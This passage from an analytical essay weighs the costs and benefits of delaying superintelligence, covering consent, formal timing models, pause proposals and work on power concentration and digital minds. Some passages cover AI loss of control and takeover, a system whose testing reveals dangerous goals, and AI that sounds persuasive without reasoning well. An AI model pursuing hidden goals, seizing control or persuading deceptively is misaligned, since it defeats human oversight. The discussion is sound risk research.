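| 10% | 85 | 48% |

If the risk is 20% now, the 85-year-old should want AI immediately, while the 30-year-old should want to wait decades. The young lose little by waiting, since they will probably still be alive when AI is safer. Seriously ill people of any age are in the same position as the old.

Poor people often have reasons to hurry too. Bostrom points out that people with bad lives have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. He says poor people also have fewer years left on average than rich people, though the younger populations of poorer countries narrow the gap. But if a new treatment reached only rich countries for its first 30 years, many poor people would bear the risk of the launch and die before the treatment reached them.

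Some philosophers think a benefit of a given size matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the old, the ill and the poor would gain most from it. But this depends on how we judge who is worse off. An 80-year-old has fewer years left than a 20-year-old, but has already had 60 more.

Bostrom rejects the idea that people are better off simply because they have already lived longer. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get the only dose of a drug, which would let either of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim. Comparing whole lifespans is more plausible, and he estimates that in rich countries people around 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. That again favours speed, though he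 is unsure about poor countries, where many infants die.

This argument gives priority to the people with the worst prospects before the launch. If we judge by outcomes instead, the worst-off people in any scenario are the small children whom a failed launch would kill, and giving them priority is a reason for caution. How much an egalitarian should want to hurry therefore depends on whether equality concerns people's chances or how their lives turn out.

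The "full cup" view would favour a much longer wait. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but further years add little, as if a life were a cup that can only hold so much. A healthy 30-year-old who would probably reach 70 anyway would gain little from living for centuries but could lose four decades. A 75-year-old has little to gain or lose, so the interests of the young dominate.

Bostrom thinks people who hold the full cup view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives even in poor health, but weaker evidence that a 500th year would be worth as much as a 30th, since nobody has lived that long.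 Someone could accept that later years are valuable and still think that getting everyone to 70 should come first.

### Who should decide?

Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, an individual can't opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström therefore argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require unanimity, because that would amount to a permanent ban. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and guesses that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand-year life.

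In the comments, Kulveit made a related complaint that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. He also expected the real decision about AI to come from processes that are far from ideal, so it is still useful to know what would serve people's interests.

Consent is also harder to apply here than in medicine, because waiting harms people who may not agree to it. If a majority votes for a ten-year delay, a dying minority loses its chance of a cure. Young children can't consent to either option. A vote would at least let people weigh these losses themselves, whereas now a few companies and governments make the decision.

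Polls suggest that many people would vote to wait. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's authors. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the figure, and they also cite 2023 polling in which about 60% supported a six-month pause.

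Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and the 64% figure doesn't measure how long people would wait or what risk they would accept if AI offered them a much longer life. It also isn't evidence that they value delay for its own sake, since someone who wants superintelligence delayed until it is safe might be happy for it to arrive next year if it were proven safe by then.

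## Does extra time lower existential risk?

Extra time could lower existential risk or raise it. People who want to delay superintelligence until it is safe usually assume that the delay helps to make it safe, but researchers could spend the time badly, and humanity would face its other dangers for longer. In the formula, S′ is the yearly change in the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and it is negative if the delay raises the risk.

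### The safest date

Bostrom mentions a minimal model of this choice that Damon Binder published in 2021. It weighs the state risk that builds up while humanity waits against the transition risk of launching AI. Let h be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that advanced AI would have prevented, such as a war or an engineered pandemic. Let P be the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe, which starts at P₀ and falls at a rate r as safety work advances. If AI launches after T years, the chance of avoiding both dangers is

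S(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − P₀e^(−rT))

The first factor is the chance of reaching the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Another year of waiting reduces the launch risk by about rP. It also adds a background risk of h, but this matters only if the launch would have gone well, so the cost is h(1 − P). Waiting lowers the total risk as long as rP is larger than h(1 − P), so the safest moment to launch is when

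P = h / (h + r)

Bostrom's basic timing model gives the same kind of rule, with an individual's yearly risk of dying in place of humanity's.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 10% risk, safety work reduces that risk at a rate of 5% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. The safest plan is to wait about 33 years, until the launch risk is about 2%. The total risk falls from 10% to about 5.1%, most of which is background risk during the wait. The first year of waiting cuts the total by about 0.4 percentage points, and the first ten years provide about three-fifths of the full reduction.

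The table shows how much depends on the two rates when the launch risk starts at 10%.

| Background risk per year | Safety progress per year | Best wait | Total risk with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 78 years | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 33 years | 5.1% |
| 1% | 5% | None | 10% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 15 years | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5 years | 9.95% |

In the last row, the best plan is to wait almost ten years, but this lowers the total risk by only 0.05 percentage points. So the optimal wait can be long even when waiting reduces risk very little.

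If the risk from transformative AI starts at 10% and falls by 5% a year, waiting helps as long as the background risk is below about 0.56% a year. The natural risk is far lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, cited in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), estimate that the chance of natural causes wiping out humanity in any year is less than one in 870,000. If that were the only background danger, the best wait would be about 170 years. The case for hurrying must therefore rest on dangers that people create, including the misuse of existing AI systems.

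Decision-makers may also use a different value for h, the yearly risk of waiting. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch transformative AI at a risk of about 17%, even if waiting until the risk fell to 2% would be safest for humanity. Better safety methods might then lead to an earlier launch instead of a safer one. If a breakthrough halved the current risk of launching from 50% to 25%, this government would launch about 14 years sooner, at the same 17% risk.

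### Could faster progress be safer?

The background risk may not be constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can make humanity safer if that risk depends on how advanced technology is.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe. If this takes 100 years, the risk is about 9.5%. At twice the speed it takes 50 years, and the risk is about 4.9%. In general, let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly hazard at that level. The cumulative hazard is

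H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator because faster progress means less time at each level.

If technology never becomes safe enough, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and catastrophe is certain, however fast technology advances. If technology does eventually become safe, faster progress gets humanity there sooner. The worst choice is to stop advancing while technology is still dangerous, since even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it persists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

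"Existential Risk and Growth" argues that wealth could make later technology safe. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise while societies are poor and fall once they are rich, which economists call a Kuznets curve. In one of the paper's simulations, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same calculation, halting all technological progress for a year would lower that chance by about 0.07 points, so the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by a tenth of a point.

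This result changes if the danger comes from making advances, not from living with them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard grow with the speed of progress to the power of ζ (zeta). Without any response from policy, doubling the speed through some range of technology has the following effect on the total risk from that range:

- If ζ is 0, the risk roughly halves, because humanity spends half as long there.
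- If ζ is 1, it stays the same. Each advance is like a turn at Russian roulette, with the same danger however quickly the turns follow one another.
- If ζ is 2, it roughly doubles, because rushing makes each advance more dangerous.

A good policy response makes speed less harmful. A burst of dangerous advances gives people a reason to take stricter precautions, and some precautions protect against many dangers at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases guards against those from any biology laboratory in the area. In their model, when society is already making sacrifices for safety, faster progress can lower the total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1.

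None of this shows that faster AI would be safer. The main result is about accelerating all technology together. In one of the paper's examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on an unchanged schedule, and survival goes from possible to impossible. Delaying AI while other research continues is closer to the reverse of that example. The model with policy also assumes that governments respond optimally, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that real policy is far from optimal.

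Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say in the abstract of a newer version, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping technology in general. But for a risk that people face once, when they launch AI, the launch date matters mainly because of what they do before it.

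### Which year is worth most?

In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, should try to gain time instead. They particularly wanted extra time just before AGI. In their example, a company is about to deploy a very powerful system when a test reveals that it has dangerous goals. The company stops and warns its competitors, which gives everyone more time.

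By the time AI systems were close to AGI, there would be more alignment researchers, and they would understand the problem better. They would know what kind of system they had to make safe, and AI assistants could help them. Larsen and colleagues guessed that a year of research with such assistants could plausibly be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022. That estimate matters only if the assistants help with safety more than with building stronger AI. Slowing AI research early would also postpone AGI by a year, but it wouldn't by itself add a year of work with near-AGI systems.

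Bostrom's multiphase model develops a similar idea. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can only work on weaker systems, and they make moderate progress. Once it exists but before anyone deploys it widely, they can study the AGI itself. Bostrom expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. After that, progress returns to its moderate pre-AGI pace for several years and finally becomes very slow. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years once the system is ready.

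An example shows how much the timing could matter. Suppose the launch risk is 10%, an early year of safety work removes a twentieth of it, and a year of safety work with the finished system removes half. Each year of delay also carries a background risk of 0.1%. The late year alone reduces the launch risk from 10% to 5%, for a net gain of about 4.9 percentage points. Adding the early year reduces it only from 5% to 4.75%, for a net gain of about 0.15 points, so the late year is worth more than thirty times as much.

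Bostrom goes further, finding that it is often best to speed up the period before AGI. In one case where AGI would otherwise take five years to arrive, the best launch time in his model is after 1.3 years. But that model, like his basic one, includes the deaths of existing people during the wait. Someone who wants only to minimise existential risk can accept his case for a late pause but reject his case for speeding up before it.

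Extra time can also let developers test how dangerous a system is. Bostrom adds periodic safety tests to the model, in which a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. Testing makes extra time more useful, provided that the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

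### A month of delay during the final approach

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the last stretch of AI development in more detail, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Running the current model poses one risk (state risk), and each step to a stronger model poses another (transition risk). Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both.

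If development pauses for a month and then continues as before, the cumulative hazard falls by about

m × A − w

Here m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the hazard still to come (earlier, A was the value of the years before AI), and w is the hazard of running the current model for another month. A pause lowers the risk only if the knowledge it produces removes more hazard than running the current model for longer adds.

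Gan's numbers are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group put the risk of losing control of AI at 75% over a full-speed takeoff, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.0024, a month at the start lowers that hazard by about 0.117, so a one-month pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. A 12-month pause would reduce it to 40%, but Gan chose m to produce that figure, so the 40% is an assumption.

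Many people think the risk is much lower than 75%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put it at 5% to 10%. If all the hazards were smaller by the same factor, the 12-month pause would lower a 10% risk to about 4%.

Earlier months are worth more in Gan's model. From about month 16 of the 18, a pause makes things worse, because the current AI is already dangerous to run and new knowledge can prevent little of the remaining hazard. Even the start of Gan's scenario is close to AGI, with AI that can already write all the software. That is roughly the period Larsen and colleagues had in mind, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for time at the end.

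Gan also tests whether pausing later in those 18 months could be better. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time for a year-long pause is still the beginning. If half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful for later ones, waiting brings almost no benefit. When both are true, the best start moves to about month 9. The pause then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45, so the start date matters much less here than whether the pause happens at all.

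### What would people do with the time?

Some proposals to slow AI development say a good deal about how companies should use their computing power in the meantime. In *How to Pace the US Frontier*, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project listed four options, which Gan compares:

- a temporary pause in improving the strongest models, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%
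- a rule that companies may use only older models, for example nine months behind, to do AI research
- a limit on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1% a month

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for a slower pace in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan summarises it, he thought this could add a year or two for work on alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing. He also argued that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

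In Gan's model, the benefit of a pause depends heavily on how the company uses its computing power. If it gives all of that power to customers, it learns about safety at half the usual rate, mostly from watching its existing models. If it moves the power it used for building stronger models into safety research, it learns at a little over twice the usual rate. A year-long pause of the second kind at the start, followed by development at the original pace, cuts the 75% risk to 15%.

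If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can be harmful, because companies take the same steps as before but spend more time running dangerous systems. In that case, the minimum shares raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, and a longer version of the rule about older models raises it by about 17. An advocate of delay therefore needs a reason to think that safety research works.

### Do technologies become safe through use?

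Barnett thinks technologies become safe through use, and he bases this view on the history of earlier inventions. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer after people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks the same has happened with language models, which have become better at doing what users want. On this view, a pause mostly interrupts this learning.

The commenter titotal agreed that people learn to adapt as a technology spreads, but pointed out that this is harder when change is very fast. Barnett's history can therefore support the case for a slower pace. If a new generation of AI arrives every few months, developers may have to replace a system before they understand its faults. A delay that leaves existing AI in use would give them more time to learn from it.

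Learning from accidents also requires that people can still act on the lessons afterwards. After a plane crash, investigators can study the wreckage and change the design of other planes. If an AI system took permanent control, nobody could make such corrections. Barnett could reply that smaller failures would come first and serve as warnings, which is plausible if weak and strong systems fail in similar ways. If they don't, neither everyday use nor safety research on today's models will help as much as people hope, and a pause close to AGI becomes relatively more valuable.

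### What if progress builds up during a pause?

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. One is that progress could catch up explosively afterwards, leaving people no chance to get used to the intermediate systems. If the pause lasted long enough, someone might be able to run a dangerous model on a home computer.

In Gan's model, this build-up isn't always harmful. Suppose safety research achieves nothing and a company pauses for a year at the start, when its models are fairly safe. When it resumes, it has more computing power and passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster, so the total risk falls by nearly 5 percentage points. But this assumes that the danger of each step doesn't depend on speed, as when ζ is 1. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, catching up quickly could raise the risk.

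The company could also use the additional computing power for safety. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year. A company that used half of its computing power to develop stronger models before the pause would need only an eighth afterwards to advance at the original speed, which leaves much more for safety research. This works only if someone makes companies keep to the original speed. For a longer pause, limits on research would also matter, because better algorithms can accumulate just as chips can. The international halt that Scher and colleagues propose includes such limits.

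### Rivals, secrecy and control

A pause may also move dangerous work to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret projects, according to Bostrom. An exemption for national security could shift research to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Even the campaign for a pause might convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify the race.

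A pause can raise existential risk if it lets a less careful rival launch first. Suppose a careful company would launch AI with a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, a pause would reduce that to 15%, and a careless rival would launch with a 40% risk. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if the chance that it lets the rival launch first is less than one in five.

Larsen and colleagues considered a version of this objection in 2022. They thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together had a lead of more than six months over less careful competitors. They also favoured measures, such as independent audits, that would slow the whole field or spread to new companies. But they accepted that the trade-off was real, and Larsen considered it the strongest argument against buying time.

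According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimated in 2026 that the leading country was four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. That might allow a pause of several months without an agreement, but not the 33-year wait in the earlier example. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as technology. A year's delay could reduce the risk if every serious competitor took part, but could raise it if only one careful company did.

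International agreements also create dangers. Some countries might cheat, and accusations of cheating could start a conflict. Strict enforcement might require surveillance and control that make a totalitarian future more likely, and a short pause might become a permanent ban. Clear conditions for ending the pause would make a permanent ban less likely. Inspecting only large computing facilities would be less intrusive than controlling everyone, but it would miss more violations, especially once dangerous AI no longer needed large facilities.

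Bostrom also worries about pausing too early. If nothing much happens during the pause, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would be more useful. This is another reason to wait to pause until AGI is close, although the institutions that could carry out a pause need to exist before then. He adds that calls for a pause could do some good even if they fail, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

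### Has anyone measured the effect?

Nobody has measured how much existential risk a month of safety research removes, as Gan points out. Gan adds that Amodei's point about better models is a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator could use. Researchers can count how often today's systems misbehave in tests. To estimate the change in existential risk from those counts, they would also need to know how the tests relate to a real loss of control, and whether a method that works on current models will work on much stronger ones.

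The delay needed to limit risk could change by years depending on how productive safety research is. Gan considers a limit of about 1.6% a month on the risk from each of three companies. Keeping to this limit delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months if the research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

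## Can extra time improve the future at the same level of risk?

People could use an extra year for safety research, but also to settle who will control advanced AI, what rights digital beings should have and who may claim other planets. The preparation effect, p, is the difference such decisions make to the future if humanity survives.

On the total view, delaying by a year loses only about a billionth of a billion-year future, so even a tiny preparation effect matters. If the level of risk stays the same, whether delay is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether that effect, p, is positive or negative.

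### How good is mere survival?

In the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill argues that there is much more to gain from improving the futures in which humanity survives than from making survival certain. In his illustration, those futures are only 10% as good as they could be, so guaranteeing survival adds 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making those futures ideal adds 72%. He admits that improving the future may be much harder than ensuring survival, and calls this the strongest argument against his view.

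The low 10% figure needs defending, since a rich and peaceful future sounds close to ideal. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little animal suffering. They think it might still miss most of the achievable value, in ways its inhabitants might never notice. The law might treat vast numbers of digital beings as mere software. Civilisation might stay small when it could have filled galaxies with good lives. Or it might fill them with blissful machines, an outcome that would be nearly worthless if a good life also requires friendship and knowledge.

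Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the future's value as a product of many such factors, so one bad mistake can ruin it. For example, a civilisation that scored 90% on four factors and 10% on a fifth would achieve under 7% of the best feasible value. They point out that many past societies accepted slavery and the subjugation of women, and that the wrong was often not obvious even to the victims.

The meaning of "10% as good" here is open to challenge. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles, so a future is less than half as good as the best one if a coin flip between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Many people would refuse to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for that coin flip. For them, such a future is at least half as good as the best, so preparation could add much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view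 isn't intuitively obvious, but they find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible moral theory that avoids it.

Even if few possible futures are good, a good one could still be likely if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people aimed at flight. Extra time could help if it makes people more likely to aim for a good future.

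### What can't wait for superintelligence?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that if researchers align a superintelligence, it can solve some of the remaining problems, such as finding new drugs. But the paper expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and some problems would arise before superintelligence could help. Others have solutions that take years to set up or are available only before superintelligence arrives. Four of these problems directly affect the value of an added year.

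**Concentration of power.** Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, but an army of loyal machines would remove that check. Someone could seize power with AI well short of superintelligence, and would then control the superintelligence too. Rivals have the most reason to agree to share power while nobody knows who will win. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources after AI to a 20% chance of everything, but it would lose that reason to share once it had won. An extra year would allow time to negotiate or to pass laws on automated armies, but that opportunity would disappear if one side pulled clearly ahead during the year.

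**Digital minds.** Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, will be conscious. Companies have commercial reasons both to build AIs that seem to have feelings and to train them to deny that their interests matter. If AIs had equal voting rights, one could win elections by copying itself. Researchers won't settle what consciousness is in an extra year, but so few people have worked on rules for digital minds that a year could be enough to write useful interim ones, such as a requirement that digital minds be able to ask to stop what they are doing. During that year, however, businesses would keep selling AI companions, and people could become more used to treating them as property.

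Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so whoever first builds industry in space could come to dominate everyone else without using force. An extra year could help governments agree that nobody may send probes beyond the Solar System without wide international consent. Decisions about how to use the space beyond it could then wait until superintelligence could advise on them. However, Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he doesn't expect binding space treaties to hold, so the benefit may be small.

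**Values fixed early.** *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions run by AGI could pursue the same values for at least millions of years. For example, a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce from that copy. With an extra year, developers and governments could work out what AI systems should do in hard cases, such as when a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. An election during that year might also change who makes these decisions, for better or worse.

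Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty (strictly, the expected variance) in how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This is one person's judgement, but if it is roughly right, the year before transformative AI arrives is an unusually good time to prepare.

### Reflecting before AI, or after it

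Ord proposes in *The Precipice* that humanity make itself safe and then hold a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible. MacAskill's related idea of "viatopia" is a society that is safe, keeps many futures open and makes its major decisions thoughtfully. People could aim for such a society without knowing where it should eventually lead.

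Keeping options open can be valuable because it gives people time to make a better choice. Suppose humanity must choose permanently between two ways of settling space, one leading to a future worth 100 and the other to a future worth 20, but nobody can tell which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 60. If reflection raised the chance of choosing correctly to 90%, the expected value would be 92. Even a year that raised the chance from 50% to 51% would add 0.8, or more than 1%. But reflection adds nothing if people learn nothing from it, ignore what they learn, or find that someone else has already made the choice.

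A period of reflection before transformative AI would keep today's distribution of power and take place before anyone had superhuman tools of persuasion. But people would have to hold AI back everywhere until it ended, while still facing war and disease, and many would die before then. Long restrictions are conceivable. Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* puts the chance that legal limits with no fixed expiry date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%.

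After transformative AI, people could reflect with far better advisers and perhaps far longer lives, and patients who would have died during a delay might live to see the result. This works only if the transition hasn't already put one group in charge or fixed its values. An extra year beforehand is far too short for a long reflection, but people could more realistically use it to set up the treaties and institutions that would make one possible later.

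Participants in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* disagreed about when a pause would help this kind of work most. One commenter wanted to pause immediately, partly to improve AI's ability to reason about philosophy and to interest AI companies in the problem. Tom Davidson, who has written about how small groups could use AI to seize power, replied that a pause could plausibly be ten times as useful once AI was good enough to help.

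The commenter feared that AI would not help. Developers train AI most effectively where they can check answers quickly and easily, which they can't do in philosophy, so AI may learn to sound convincing about values without reasoning well. Davidson answered that philosophy needs only thinking, not slow experiments, so AI might speed it up more than it speeds up science. If the commenter is right, people need the early year to find ways to check AI advisers before relying on them, and a later year can't easily replace it. The commenter also saw no reason why there could be only one pause.

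### Is the future better if AI comes later?

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of the future if AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming that AI never takes over. They treated the value as the chance of reaching a near-best future, which requires avoiding four kinds of failure. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate, then MacAskill's.

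| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other global catastrophes | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| All four (the value of the future) | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

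(The last row multiplies the estimates above it. For 2045, the published totals are 14% and 4.3%, and the 14% appears to be an arithmetical slip.)

Both thought 2035 would be best. The row on other catastrophes includes extinction, which belongs to risk rather than preparation, but leaving it out hardly changes the pattern. Without it, Taylor's value for 2035 is 32% higher than for 2027, instead of 31%.

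The peak in the middle comes largely from two opposing dangers. If AI arrives soon, progress will probably be very fast, and one company or government could gain a decisive lead before anyone else reacts. If it arrives late, China is more likely to lead, and Taylor and MacAskill think a Chinese lead would be much more likely to leave a handful of people in control.

For example, Taylor estimates that the danger from a decisive American lead is lower for 2045 than for 2027, but the danger from a decisive Chinese lead is higher. She puts the chance of an American lead at 85% for 2027 and 35% for 2045, and the chance that a small group then seizes control at 22% and 7%, so the chance of both happening falls from about 19% to 2%. The chance of a Chinese lead rises from 10% to 50%. She puts the chance that such a lead results in extreme concentration of power at about 50% for both years, so the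 chance of both happening rises from 5% to 25%.

The result therefore depends heavily on one guess about China. If the danger were the same whichever country led, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would keep rising, from 79% for 2027 to about 92% for 2035 and 94% for 2045. American democracy could also weaken over two decades. Taylor describes several of her numbers as "illegible guesses", and she and MacAskill say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day.

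AI arriving late is also different from people delaying it. In Forethought's comparison, late arrival is partly a sign that AI is hard to improve, which is one reason to expect slower progress afterwards. A pause wouldn't make AI harder to improve. And if a pause bound both countries, China wouldn't necessarily catch up. Forethought's simplest point, that governments would have longer to understand the problem and get used to current AI, applies most directly to a deliberate delay.

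### How waiting could make the future worse

If a delay held back only the United States, authoritarian governments could gain influence even if the level of risk stayed the same. A war or pandemic during the delay might also leave humanity alive but less democratic and less willing to cooperate. Forethought adds that people who worry about neglected issues such as digital minds currently have unusual access to the leading AI companies. They would probably lose some of that access as the field grew or governments took over.

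*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests starting the period of rapid AI progress earlier. Finding better algorithms now would leave fewer to discover all at once later, so the changes could be spread over a longer time. The paper's main concern is that technology will speed up while people and institutions don't. It quotes Robert Kennedy's view that the United States would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had only 24 hours to decide. An extra year before transformative AI gives people longer to prepare, but not longer to decide once a crisis begins. They could have less time to decide if computing power builds up during that year.

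### Does a better future count as lower risk?

Whether preparation is a separate reason for delay depends partly on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 and a year of preparation makes it less likely that a small group will rule forever. (The example leaves out the postponement cost and the value of the year itself.)

| Outcome | Value | Chance without delay | Chance with a year's delay |
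|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Permanent rule by a small group | 10 | 30% | 27% |
| A lasting open society | 60 | 60% | 63% |

The delay raises the expected value from 39 to 40.5. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the risk stays at 10% and the whole gain of 1.5 comes from preparation. In that case, extra time is valuable even though it doesn't lower existential risk.

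Under the broader definition, which Ord uses, permanent rule by a small group is also an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy most of humanity's potential. Extra time then lowers existential risk from 40% to 37%, and the same gain of 1.5 comes entirely from that reduction. Someone using this definition could truthfully say that the extra time is valuable only because it lowers existential risk. Someone using the narrower definition would disagree, even if they accepted every probability and value in the table.

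Even on the broad definition of existential risk, some gains don't come from lowering it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. Preventing that would improve the future, but losing 1% of resources is far less than losing most of humanity's potential. The paper also mentions a global dictatorship that a revolution could overthrow but almost certainly wouldn't. Humanity would technically keep its potential but lose most of the value it could expect.

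The broad definition also has an awkward consequence if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that a pleasant future can fall far short of the best possible one. A common-sense utopia that permanently achieved only a tenth of what was possible would count as an existential catastrophe, even though its hundred billion people would be free and wonderfully happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this by using the term only for futures of almost no value. On their definition, preparation is a large reason to want more time, separate from lowering existential risk.

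## How much must a year of delay cut risk to be worth it?

A year of delay that would be a loss at constant risk becomes worthwhile if it makes catastrophe unlikely enough. From the formula for the value of delay, the chance of avoiding catastrophe must rise by at least

(S(c − p) − A′) / F

The top line is the value lost to the delay at constant risk, and F is the value of a successful transition. If the year brings no gain from preparation, p is zero.

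On the total view, with a billion-year future, this comes to about one part in a billion. In Bostrom's model, F is 1,400 years of life for each person alive today, and a year's delay at a constant 20% risk means a net loss of 27 years. The delay therefore has to cut the risk by

27 / 1,400 ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. At the actual death rate the net loss is 7.5 years, and the required cut falls to about 0.5 points. If AI would extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the model's own death rate gives about 0.3 points. With 60 years and the actual death rate, the delay is a gain even if it doesn't make AI any safer.

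For existing people, the required cut can't exceed about 0.6 percentage points, however long or good life after AI would be. A year's delay harms only those who die during it and would otherwise have survived the launch, which at the actual death rate is 0.76% × 0.8, or about 0.6% of the population. This limit disappears if people discount future benefits, because those who survive the wait then also lose by getting the benefits later. With a 3% discount rate, the required cut is zero if life after AI is no better than life now, but about 1.5 points if it is twice as good.

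### What people say they would accept

In an online discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he would accept a year of delay if it cut existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Most of that figure allows for things that could go wrong during the delay, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, he would accept a year's delay for a cut of 0.002 points. About 0.7% of the population dies each year, so this lower figure implies that an existential catastrophe is roughly 350 times as bad as the death of everyone alive.

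Another participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner, and guessed that society would accept something closer to 0.01%. Greenblatt replied that governments already tolerate large nuclear risks. He also suspected that people might refuse to speed AI up by a year if doing so added that much risk, yet also refuse to slow it down by a year to cut risk by the same amount.

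A third participant, who favoured faster progress, thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1%, because societies spend so much on healthcare and so little on preventing extinction. One reply was that most people consider a death in old age much less bad than the death of a child or a young adult. If a death in old age counts between a fifth and a tenth as much, the yearly toll of 0.7% falls to about 0.1%.

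Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one, since nearly a billion people would die in that decade. His threshold is therefore between 0.1 and 10 percentage points per year of delay.

| Standpoint | Cut in risk needed for a year of delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Total view, billion-year future | 0.0000001 |
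| Greenblatt, if deaths are the only cost | 0.002 |
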